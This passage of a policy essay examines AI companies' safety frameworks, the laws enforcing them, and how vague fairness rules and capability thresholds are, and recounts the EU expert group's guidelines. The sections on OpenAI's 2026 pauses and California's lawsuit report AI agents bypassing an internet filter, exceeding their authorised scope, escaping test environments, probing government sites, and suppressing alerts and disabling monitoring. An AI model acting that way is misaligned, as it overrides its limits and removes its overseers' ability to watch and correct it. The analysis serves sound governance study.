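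Raman and colleagues also cite a survey in which, they say, 51% to 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, who ran the survey for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), asked a narrower question. Their 76 experts rated 27 measures, including red lines that a third party would set and that would immediately halt development or deployment if a model crossed them. Between 51% and 78% agreed that these red lines would effectively reduce risk, depending on whether the risk involved critical services, democracy, weapons or discrimination.

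The experts did not compare red lines set by outsiders with those set by companies, so the survey shows confidence in external limits but not who they think should set them. The survey also assumed that the law would require each measure and that competent regulators would oversee it. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry. Still, the experts supported limits on discrimination as well as weapons, which suggests that external limits appeal both to those who study present harms and to those who study catastrophe.

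### Safety researchers on self-policing

Khlaaf and Myers West count organisations focused on "AI safety" among those that have weakened the old engineering standards. Yet some of the harshest criticism of how companies police themselves comes from safety researchers. Collman and colleagues reviewed the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as of March 2025. They asked how likely a company was to fail to anticipate, detect or find a safeguard against a dangerous ability, and how much risk would remain after every available precaution. The policies hardly addressed these questions, and none stated how much remaining risk the company considered acceptable.

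Collman and colleagues also think the companies trust their tests too much. A test shows the least a model can do, because a user may later get more out of it with better instructions or further training. Treating the result as the most it can do makes a threshold look further away than it is. Collman and colleagues suspect that commercial pressure partly explains this, since an honest estimate of the total risk could frighten investors and persuade politicians to intervene.

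Outsiders have trouble telling when a company has broken its own policy. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), a paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects complaints that the policies are too vague, too narrow and too hard to verify. It cites a British government recommendation that several observers with the same information should be able to agree on whether a model has reached a threshold. If the company's own staff could reasonably disagree about that, a regulator would struggle to prove a breach.

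Pistillo wants standards bodies to draw up a shared list of precursory abilities, the component skills that a model would need before it could do something dangerous. Every company could then adopt the list, and outsiders could compare the results. He suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could start by finding a preliminary consensus among developers. This might speed up the process, but it would also give the industry the first say in the standard used to judge it.

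The non-profit SaferAI has tried to measure how much the policies commit companies to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance.

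A low score against nuclear power's standards may only mean that AI is a young industry. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve policies on each criterion. The answer was 54% overall, three times the median. The gap varied between parts of risk management:

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with the best practice of every company |
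|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, even though a company can appoint an executive responsible for risk or let internal auditors check its decisions without a better scientific understanding of AI. Only Anthropic described such an executive role in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Many policies also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision.

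The scores have their own weaknesses. SaferAI's staff took the criteria from a framework that one of the scorers had helped write, and judging vague text against 65 criteria involves a good deal of opinion. The scorers looked for written commitments but did not assess how good they were or whether companies kept them. A careful company that wrote little down would therefore score worse than one that made many promises and broke them. To find out whether companies keep their promises, one has to look at what they did when doing so became difficult.

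### Do the policies hold under pressure?

Anthropic has gradually removed the firmest commitments to stop from its policy. In the first version, published in 2023, it promised to arrange its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman and colleagues noticed that this promise was gone by March 2025, though Anthropic still committed to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place.

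A comprehensive rewrite of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, weakened that undertaking as well. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Although Anthropic has promised to do less, the new policy added regular risk reports, so outsiders may learn more about what the company is doing.

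A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops while the others continue, less careful companies will build the most capable models, and the world may be no safer. But a pledge that depends on having a lead is weakest when the race is closest, when companies are also most tempted to cut corners. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company feeling responsible.

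The AI policy publication *Transformer* headlined its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Within six months, OpenAI had begun a series of voluntary pauses. In August, it restricted work on Astra and disclosed that it had suspended some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

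More pauses followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and by the 25th had announced a pause in other training and testing of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

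These decisions are evidence against the claim that companies will never put safety before profit, but weaker evidence that the threshold policies work. The clearest success for a policy came in August, when a threshold in OpenAI's framework prompted the restriction on Astra.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case, because the reported problem was the model's behaviour, while OpenAI's capability thresholds cover what a model can do. The framework's thresholds for weapons, cyberattack and automated research would not have stopped a model merely for exceeding its instructions. OpenAI's separate framework for California and the EU has tiers for loss of control, so a legal duty may have played some part, but those tiers also measure ability.

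Publicity fits the timing of the long pauses better. OpenAI's staff had seen warnings in May, June and early July, but the tests continued, and the long pauses came only after the attack on Hugging Face had become public. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

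But some executives had believed that OpenAI's test environment was secure until the attack showed otherwise, and they might have paused even if nobody outside the company had heard about it. The damage, the bad press and the threat of legal action all came within a few weeks, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed to the pause. The events before the attack are more revealing, because OpenAI already had a threshold policy when its staff received those warnings, and the policy did not make it stop.

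OpenAI also decided for itself when each pause would end. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reported that training would resume once the company was confident it had additional safeguards. A nuclear operator usually has to satisfy a regulator before restarting a reactor it shut down after an accident.

### What the law now requires

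When the first threshold policies appeared in 2023, a company could abandon its own policy without breaking any law on frontier AI. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and Stelling and colleagues note that each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

A fine of that size is unlikely to deter the largest companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that the AI industry brought California $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a commitment to stop training under precise conditions is much easier to break than a statement that the company "may consider" stopping. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

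The industry influenced the law as well as the policies. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill and gave up provisions on safety and liability after technology companies lobbied them.

Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) found that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees the law protects as whistleblowers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, had recommended whistleblower protection along with outside evaluation, because an employee may be the only person able to reveal that a company is ignoring its own rules. The narrower coverage matters for cases like OpenAI's, where employees say they warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack on Hugging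 Face.

Other states have followed California. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that the laws of California, New York and Illinois all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

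Illinois does the most to check companies' self-policing because its law adds audits, starting in 2028. An auditor can ask for test results and internal messages that the public never sees, and can find a broken promise before it causes an accident. But the auditor will mostly check whether the company follows its own framework, and if that framework sets no limit on risk, the audit cannot add one. 2028 is also a long way off for an industry in which OpenAI's models went from the High to the Critical level in cybersecurity within seven months.

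The EU has the largest penalties. Since 2 August 2026, Article 101 of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which can compare what the companies promised with what they did.

The White House has taken a much lighter approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Stelling and colleagues found similar measures missing, so companies that carried them out would be easier to trust. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’: Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) describes it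 as voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but not a fine.

Under binding laws, companies now face legal consequences if they hide their policies or fail to follow them. But developers still choose their own thresholds or tiers under both California's law and the EU Code, and neither specifies what probability of disaster the public is prepared to accept.

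### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law, Senate Bill 53, did not apply to the attack on Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, thinks this was a mistake. The damage was far smaller than the catastrophes that the law defines.

Bonta instead relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which is specific to AI. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI had meanwhile assured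 the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. The state's allegations remain unproven.

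If the state wins on the claim of deception, voluntary safety policies could become more binding than they look. A company may not have to promise constant oversight, but breaking a public promise to provide it can count as misleading the public. A win would therefore partly address the complaint that AI companies police themselves, without any new law on AI. At least eight other states have also sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot has already harmed children and deceived adults with dangerous advice.

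But suing over broken promises may lead companies to promise less and disclose less. The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A careful lawyer may advise the next company not to give prosecutors similar evidence. Compulsory reporting reduces this problem because companies cannot protect themselves by staying silent about incidents they must report.

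A court can also act only after something has gone wrong, and only against the company in the case. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, is investigating the whole industry.

Two days after Bonta sued, California published recommendations for further legislation. They cover safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Writing such standards into law would give legislators part of the decision about acceptable risk that Senate Bill 53 leaves to the companies.

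## Are trustworthiness lists vaguer than capability thresholds?

Lawmakers who turn safety policies or lists of principles into law need wording that an inspector can apply. Safety researchers say that trustworthiness lists lack such wording, but some of them also call threshold policies too vague, so the same test should apply to both.

A rule is vague, as the term is used here, if its wording alone could lead two competent assessors with the same evidence about a system to disagree on whether the system passes. Two police officers who trust the same radar reading will agree on whether a driver broke a limit of 50 kilometres an hour, but may disagree on whether the driver kept to "a safe speed". If they disagree because one distrusts the radar, they need a better radar, and rewriting the rule would not help. A precise rule can still be a bad one, since a speed limit can be much too high.

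### What does "fair" require?

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to our bank for a loan. In group A, 50 would default, and in group B, 20 would. The bank rejects everyone its model predicts will default. In both groups, the model correctly flags 80% of the people who would default and wrongly flags 20% of those who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
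| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Defaulters rejected | 40 | 16 |
| Reliable borrowers rejected | 10 | 16 |
| All rejections | 50 | 32 |
| Share of rejections that were right | 80% | 50% |

One assessor passes the model because a reliable borrower has the same 20% chance of rejection in either group, a standard that statisticians call error rate balance. A second fails it on predictive parity, because half the people the bank rejected in group B would have repaid, compared with a fifth in group A. A third fails it on statistical parity, because it rejects 50 people from one group and 32 from the other. All three have read the figures correctly, and each is using a reasonable definition of fairness.

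The bank cannot improve its way out of the conflict between the first two assessors. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with a short equation:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the share of a group that would default, and PPV is the share of rejections that are right. FNR is the share of defaulters the model misses, and FPR is the share of reliable borrowers it rejects. To satisfy the second assessor, the bank needs a PPV of 80% in group B too. If the model still catches 80% of defaulters there, FPR has to be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. The bank would then reject 4 of the 80 reliable borrowers in group B but 10 of the 50 in group A. A reliable borrower in group A would be four times as likely to be refused a loan, so the first assessor would fail the model. A conflict like this must arise whenever the groups default at different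 rates, unless the model never rejects a reliable borrower.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores, such as an estimated probability of default. Their three conditions were that a given score should mean the same probability of default in each group, that people who would default should have the same average score in each group, and that people who would repay should also have the same average score in each group. A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal rates of default. Meeting them approximately requires data close to one of those two cases. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, so a human loan officer who estimated the same probabilities would face the same conflict.

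This disagreement arose over COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica studied its scores in Broward County, Florida, and found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Using the same data, Chouldechova found that both were right. Because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, a tool that met Northpointe's standard could not also meet ProPublica's.

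Choosing between the standards partly means choosing whose interests come first. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that predictive parity tends to matter more to the person making the decision, and error rates to the people applying. A bank wants a rejection to mean the same thing in every group, while a reliable borrower wants the same chance of a loan as reliable borrowers in other groups. Kleinberg and his colleagues deliberately did not recommend one definition over another. The European experts' requirement that a system be free of "unfair bias" does not settle the matter either, since an assessor still has to know which biases are unfair.

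But the word "fair" does exclude some models. Suppose that 20 people in each group would default, and the model rejects 16 of them in each. It also rejects 8 reliable borrowers from group A and 32 from group B. Reliable borrowers in group B are then four times as likely to be rejected as those in group A, only a third of group B's rejections are correct compared with two thirds of group A's, and the bank rejects twice as many people from group B. All three assessors would fail this model. Saying that a developer can call any system fair is therefore an exaggeration, although it can often choose the definition under which its system looks best.

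### Oversight, privacy and transparency

Fairness is the most studied case, but other properties leave similar choices open. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024), a review of 183 publications on six of the usual requirements, describes forms of human oversight that differ greatly in how much a person does. A doctor may review every diagnosis a system suggests, or an operator may watch a self-driving car from a distance and intervene only in an emergency. An employee at our bank could check every rejection or look at a monthly report. Two assessors who knew exactly what the employee did could disagree about whether it was proper oversight.

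Other items are much clearer. Assessors would rarely disagree about whether a chatbot tells users that they are talking to a machine. Kowald and colleagues note that developers can test robustness with established measures, such as a model's accuracy, whereas assessing the human-centred requirements involves judgements about ethics, law and culture. But even an established measure needs a pass mark. Assessors who agree that a model is right 94% of the time may still disagree about whether that is accurate enough for a hospital.

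Even if every property had a clear definition, two of them could conflict. Privacy requires the bank to protect its customers' records, and transparency requires it to explain its decisions. The bank can usually give a rejected applicant a reason, such as debts too large for her income, without exposing anyone else. But an outside researcher who wants to check the whole model may need the records it learned from, and people can sometimes be recognised in those records even after the bank has removed their names. One assessor may fail the bank on transparency if it withholds the records, and another may fail it on privacy if it shares them.

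Some of these conflicts have practical solutions, such as letting the researcher study the records inside the bank under supervision. When no solution satisfies both requirements, someone has to decide which takes priority, and the list does not rank its seven properties. NIST accepts that such conflicts occur and leaves them to human judgement.

Threshold policies mostly avoid this problem because crossing any one threshold triggers a response. A model that reaches OpenAI's High level in biology needs safeguards even if it is poor at hacking, so nobody has to weigh one danger against another to decide whether the policy applies.

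### What counts as "significant" help?

The wording of the thresholds themselves is less exact than the word "threshold" suggests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the policies of six member companies as they stood in May 2025. All six had some version of the same core threshold, which a model reaches if it significantly helps people with little scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with other available resources. The companies filled in the details differently:

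| Company | Who receives the help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | a person who is not an expert in the subject | "material uplift", enough to make and use a weapon reliably | other public research or tools |
| Anthropic | people with a basic background in science or engineering | "significantly assist" | online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | an attacker with few resources | "significantly assist", giving a "substantial increase" in the ability to cause mass casualties | not stated |
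| Meta | small groups with low or moderate skill | enough to succeed at complex laboratory work | tools currently available |
| Microsoft | a low-skilled attacker | "significantly lowers the barriers" | not stated |
| OpenAI | a novice with a basic technical background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | tools of 2021 |

The Forum, the industry's own body, concedes that nobody has defined "significant". This leaves the core threshold vague, and developers have to judge for themselves how much uplift is acceptable, which makes it hard to compare one company's findings with another's.

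Better evidence would not remove the problem. In a perfect trial, 1 novice in 1,000 might succeed in making a dangerous virus without a model and 3 in 1,000 with it. The model would have tripled the chance of success but added only 0.2 percentage points. In another perfect trial, a model might raise success at an easier task from 40% to 60%, which is only 1.5 times the original rate but 20 points higher. Assessors would worry more about the first model if they looked at the ratio and more about the second if they looked at the difference. Even if the real trial of laboratory novices had proved that AI made success exactly 1.4 times as likely, people could still have argued about whether that was significant.

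The choice of baseline can matter just as much. Suppose novices succeed at some task 5% of the time with the tools of 2021, 15% of the time with the tools available today, and 18% of the time with a new model. Under OpenAI's baseline, the 2021 tools, the new model has more than tripled their chances, while under Amazon's, today's tools, it has added 3 points. The argument for a fixed year, as the Forum explains it, is that if each model is compared only with what is already available, every new one can look almost harmless while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. But a fixed year becomes a poorer guide to the current danger as other tools improve, and the Forum regards the right baseline as an open question.

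The policies also don't specify how to combine results. The Forum advises developers to consider several kinds of evidence together, including whether a model can help someone acquire materials, correct a failed laboratory procedure or release a weapon. It says nobody yet knows which combination shows that a model has reached the threshold. Two assessors could therefore accept every result and still disagree about whether the model has reached it.

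Even so, these thresholds leave fewer choices open than "fair" does. Anthropic's version specified attackers with funding, up to a year to work and no specialist knowledge at the start. A researcher could design a trial from that description, and setting a minimum increase in the success rate would remove most of the remaining doubt. To make "fair" equally exact, our bank would have to decide which groups to compare, which of the competing measures to use and how large a gap to allow.

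### Precision does not guarantee a good measurement

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, treats a threshold policy as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so a developer estimates it from test results and sorts its models into levels. The instrument has to be reliable, meaning different evaluators get consistent results, and valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to measure. The vagueness test covers only part of this. Wording can make evaluators inconsistent, but so can differences in their skill or choice of tests.

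Kasirzadeh's main example is the first version of Anthropic's policy, published in 2023 and since replaced. It defined a catastrophe as damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars that was "directly caused" by an AI model and couldn't have happened without it. Suppose an attacker uses one company's model to find a weakness in a power grid and another company's model to write the attack, and patients die when hospitals lose electricity. Assessors could agree on every event in that chain and still disagree about whether either model directly caused the deaths. Kasirzadeh also points out that a developer who tests each model alone could find all of them below the threshold even though a combination would exceed it.

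The definition's figures are clearer than the word "directly", but she finds no rigorous justification for them. A limit of 10,000 deaths would be just as easy to apply as one of 100,000, and a company wanting to avoid strict safeguards would have an incentive to argue for the higher figure.

Anthropic modelled the levels in its policy loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories. Those stop at 4, but Anthropic's scale had no upper end, and the company had not yet worked out the details of its fourth level. Kasirzadeh worried that Anthropic could keep postponing strict measures to levels it had not defined. According to the Forum, Anthropic had added an upper threshold for weapons by May 2025, but its key phrase, "substantially uplift", also needs a definition.

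A numerical rule can be clear and still give a misleading result. xAI's limit of fewer than 1 in 20 answers to restricted questions is clear, since anyone who runs the same questions can count the answers, but those questions may not resemble what a determined attacker would ask. Kasirzadeh makes the same point about red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The result depends on how inventive the testers are, and no team can try every input.

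Measures of fairness have this weakness too. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the data record who is arrested again. If the police are quicker to arrest members of one group, a tool can satisfy a fairness measure exactly and still treat that group unjustly. Adding numbers to a trustworthiness list would therefore make assessors agree more often without ensuring that they were right.

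Kasirzadeh suggests that panels with varied expertise should refine the criteria over time, and that developers should have a financial stake in classifying their models accurately. Both ideas would also suit trustworthiness lists. For example, a panel could decide what counts as adequate oversight of a lending model and revise that standard as it saw more cases.

### Have technical standards filled the gaps?

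Supporters of open wording argue that principles must be general because the right measure depends on the use. Chouldechova's work supports them, since she describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. A mistaken high-risk score does serious harm if it leads to a longer sentence. But American federal courts also use a score to decide who should receive help to avoid reoffending, and there the same mistake may bring someone extra support. Equal selection rates can make sense for jobs or university places, where the law sometimes requires them, but they are hard to justify for predictions of crime. No single formula would suit every system that the European guidelines cover.

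On this view, a list states the aim and technical standards supply the measurements. The EU's AI Act uses this arrangement. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write standards at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities presume it has met the legal requirements the standard covers.

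Work on the standards has been slow. In October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to have them ready by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft on quality management then failed to get enough support in a public enquiry that closed in January, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly to allow more time for the standards.

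The quality management standard, EN 18286, eventually passed in June 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It was the first standard to take legal effect under the Act. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, notes that it gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, which covers quality management.

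*First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, an announcement by the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, says that the standard turns legal requirements into practical processes that someone can verify. This makes the requirements clearer, because an assessor could check whether our bank has a procedure for reviewing its data and whether its staff followed it. But a quality management standard covers how an organisation runs its work and does not contain a measure of fairness or a level of bias at which a model fails.

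Two other drafts address the disputed words more directly. The draft on risk management, which was open for public comment in Germany until 11 November 2026, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. But the draft itself "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary by the German standards institute DIN. The standard is meant to make a trustworthiness law precise, yet it has the same gap that critics found in the companies' threshold policies.

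The draft on bias sets out concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating it. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the bias it addresses includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" of the system. If the final version leaves the choice of measure to that specification, one bank could specify equal error rates across groups and another could specify equally accurate rejections. The wording would be less vague, because an assessor could clearly determine that both had passed, but each bank would be choosing the definition of fairness it had to meet.

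International standards may supply some of the missing detail. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the European committee adopts suitable standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC. Adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity under the Act, because the Commission must still review and cite the standard. By late 2026, European standards had given legal force to a way of organising the work, but the drafts on risk and bias were unfinished, and the risk draft let the provider decide how much risk was acceptable.

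### A difference of degree, with one exception

Capability thresholds are usually less vague than trustworthiness lists, but the difference is mostly one of degree. Both need a measure, a comparison and a pass mark, and both often leave at least one of these to the complying organisation. The ranking also varies by item. A duty to tell people they are talking to a machine is clearer than a threshold for "significant" uplift, which is clearer than a duty to be fair. Safety researchers who reject lists as vague would have to reject the main biological threshold for the same reason, or accept that people can make vague wording more exact over time.

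Fairness is the exception because of the theorem. A cautious developer who is unsure what "significant" means can add safeguards as soon as a model reaches the threshold on any reasonable reading. This may be expensive and may restrict a harmless model, but no assessor could say the developer had ignored the threshold. Our bank has no equally cautious option, because when the two groups default at different rates and nobody can predict defaults perfectly, meeting one standard of fairness means failing another. Going back to human loan officers would not help. A standards body can make the requirement exact only by deciding which group of applicants will have a legitimate complaint.

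## Who wrote the trustworthiness lists, and can they be enforced?

If a standards body has to choose which applicants will have a legitimate complaint, it matters who sits on it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports in *Bias baked in* (2025) that experts from technology companies dominate the private bodies that write Europe's AI standards. It based this finding partly on interviews with more than ten people active in standard-setting. Members of the expert group that wrote the 2019 European guidelines had already made a similar complaint about their own group.

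Who writes a list also affects whether it can be enforced. People who will have to follow the list have a reason to leave out requirements that would constrain them, and without those requirements a regulator has little to enforce.

### Fifty-two experts

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and gave it six months to draft ethics guidelines and three more to revise them. The group had 52 members, and industry was the largest bloc. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, published in English by the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. With lobby associations included, the total was 26, half the group. They found only four experts in ethics. Loi, Gießler and colleagues (2019), in *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, counted 24 members from business, 17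 academics, 5 from civil society and 6 others.

Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that the group was too dominated by industry. The software company SAP, for instance, had an employee in the group, belonged to a lobby association that had a seat, and had the group's chairman on its supervisory board. The group had no academic expert on data protection.

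Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator at the Commission, gives a more favourable account in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. She argues that companies belonged in the group because they would have to put voluntary guidelines into practice. The group adopted its text by consensus, so no faction could impose its views on the others. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but nobody did.

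Consensus protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also lets a determined minority block a proposal. With half the seats, industry could not have written whatever it wanted, but it had more than enough members to keep out a prohibition that companies disliked. A signature is also weak evidence of agreement, since not every member agreed with every statement, according to the first page of the guidelines.

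### What happened to the red lines

The group asked the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they proposed a list that included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

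The group dropped the term "red lines" before it published any official text. *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a note by the law firm Freshfields, reports that a leaked draft had a section on red lines, with uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the draft it published on 18 December 2018, the group instead listed "critical concerns" and acknowledged that its members disagreed about how serious they were. More than 500 people and organisations commented on the published draft, but their comments came too late to have caused the change.

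Metzinger says the industry representatives pressed for the removal. Pachl names Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech companies shaping the rules governing AI*, a copy of a press report, says the change appeared to please Microsoft, which had no seat of its own.

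Bonefeld-Dahl describes the process differently in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019). She calls the result a "breakthrough" by a very diverse group that had worked hard to find consensus, and says companies and governments need concrete, pragmatic guidance. She does not mention red lines. The accusation therefore rests on the word of two members who lost the argument. However, successive drafts support their account of what changed, and nobody from industry seems to have offered another explanation.

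The final document states, in a passage Smuha quotes, that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and that nobody may balance them against other goals. Metzinger's summary that it contains no non-negotiable principles therefore goes slightly too far. The document also says that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the developer should not proceed with the system in that form. Shortly before the guidelines came out, Metzinger acknowledged in slides for the European Parliament that such situations can arise.

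The list includes an instruction to stop, but the developer decides when it applies. A red line against scoring citizens would have ruled out building a system to do it. Under the final text, a government could assess its own scoring system, conclude that the trade-off was acceptable and go ahead.

### The deleted section on long-term risks

The December draft by the expert group (AI HLEG) also had a short section on "potential longer-term concerns". The three concerns were AI systems with conscious experience, systems that make and act on their own moral judgements, and a general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. In a footnote, the group warned that such an intelligence might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built them in carefully.

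The section conceded that these concerns were speculative and that their probability might be very low. But because the harm could be very great, it recommended research to reduce the uncertainty. The European ethics committee's draft used much the same reasoning as Huw Price's "big bang, low bar" argument, but five years earlier.

According to Smuha, the group argued about artificial general intelligence until the last hour of its last meeting and discussed no other subject as much. The section on it was then reduced to a footnote, which said that some members thought superintelligence and artificial consciousness could be long-term risks, while many others considered this unrealistic.

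Industry does not seem to have been mainly responsible this time. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Smuha says that members often did not divide by type of organisation on this question. Metzinger therefore probably lost to different coalitions over the two deletions.

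Häggström (2019), who was outside the group, confirms part of this story in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. He helped Metzinger write material towards the end of the process, none of which reached the final version. He shared Metzinger's disappointment and quotes his judgement that the guidelines' legal basis was excellent but their real substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed". Häggström is not an independent witness, since he worked with Metzinger and agreed with him.

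Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints other parts of the newspaper article in which Metzinger gave that verdict. He called the guidelines "deliberately vague" and complained that they ignored long-term risks. He told Klöver and Fanta that Europe needed binding, enforceable rules with full democratic legitimacy. By April 2019, Metzinger, an ethicist who had helped write the best-known trustworthiness list, had thus made a version of all three of the safety side's objections to such lists, though he also called the guidelines the best text of their kind in the world.

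### Were the guidelines a way to avoid regulation?

Metzinger accused the companies of ethics-washing, which he defined as cultivating ethical debate to delay, avoid or replace regulation. The term was already in use, for example in the subtitle of Wagner's *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018).

There is some evidence that the ethics guidelines delayed work on legislation. The same expert group had to advise the Commission on legislation, but it stopped discussing laws in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late. Klöver and Fanta note that this suited DIGITALEUROPE, which saw little need for stricter laws. Pachl, from the consumer lobby, and Bonefeld-Dahl, from the technology lobby, were jointly responsible for drafting the advice, so the two lobbies would have to agree on it.

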